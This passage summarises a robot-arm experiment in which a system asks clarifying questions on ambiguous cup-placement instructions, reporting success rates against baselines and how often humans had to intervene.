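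They tested the system on a real robot arm that had to put a cup in one of two bins, with 20 clear and 20 ambiguous instructions. The diffusion policy alone succeeded with 35% of each kind. An earlier system that always picked the most likely plan succeeded with 80% of the clear instructions and 50% of the ambiguous ones. Asking questions raised these rates to 85% and 65%. With only 20 trials of each kind, that is one more success on the clear instructions and three more on the ambiguous ones, so the gains could be due to chance.

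The amount of human help differed more clearly. People controlled the robot for about 6% of the steps in an average episode, counting each question as one step. The figure was 10% when a person watched and decided when to step in, and 16% when the robot asked for help because an ensemble of policies disagreed about the action. After the policy also learned from the human corrections, the system succeeded with 90% of the clear instructions and 80% of the ambiguous ones.
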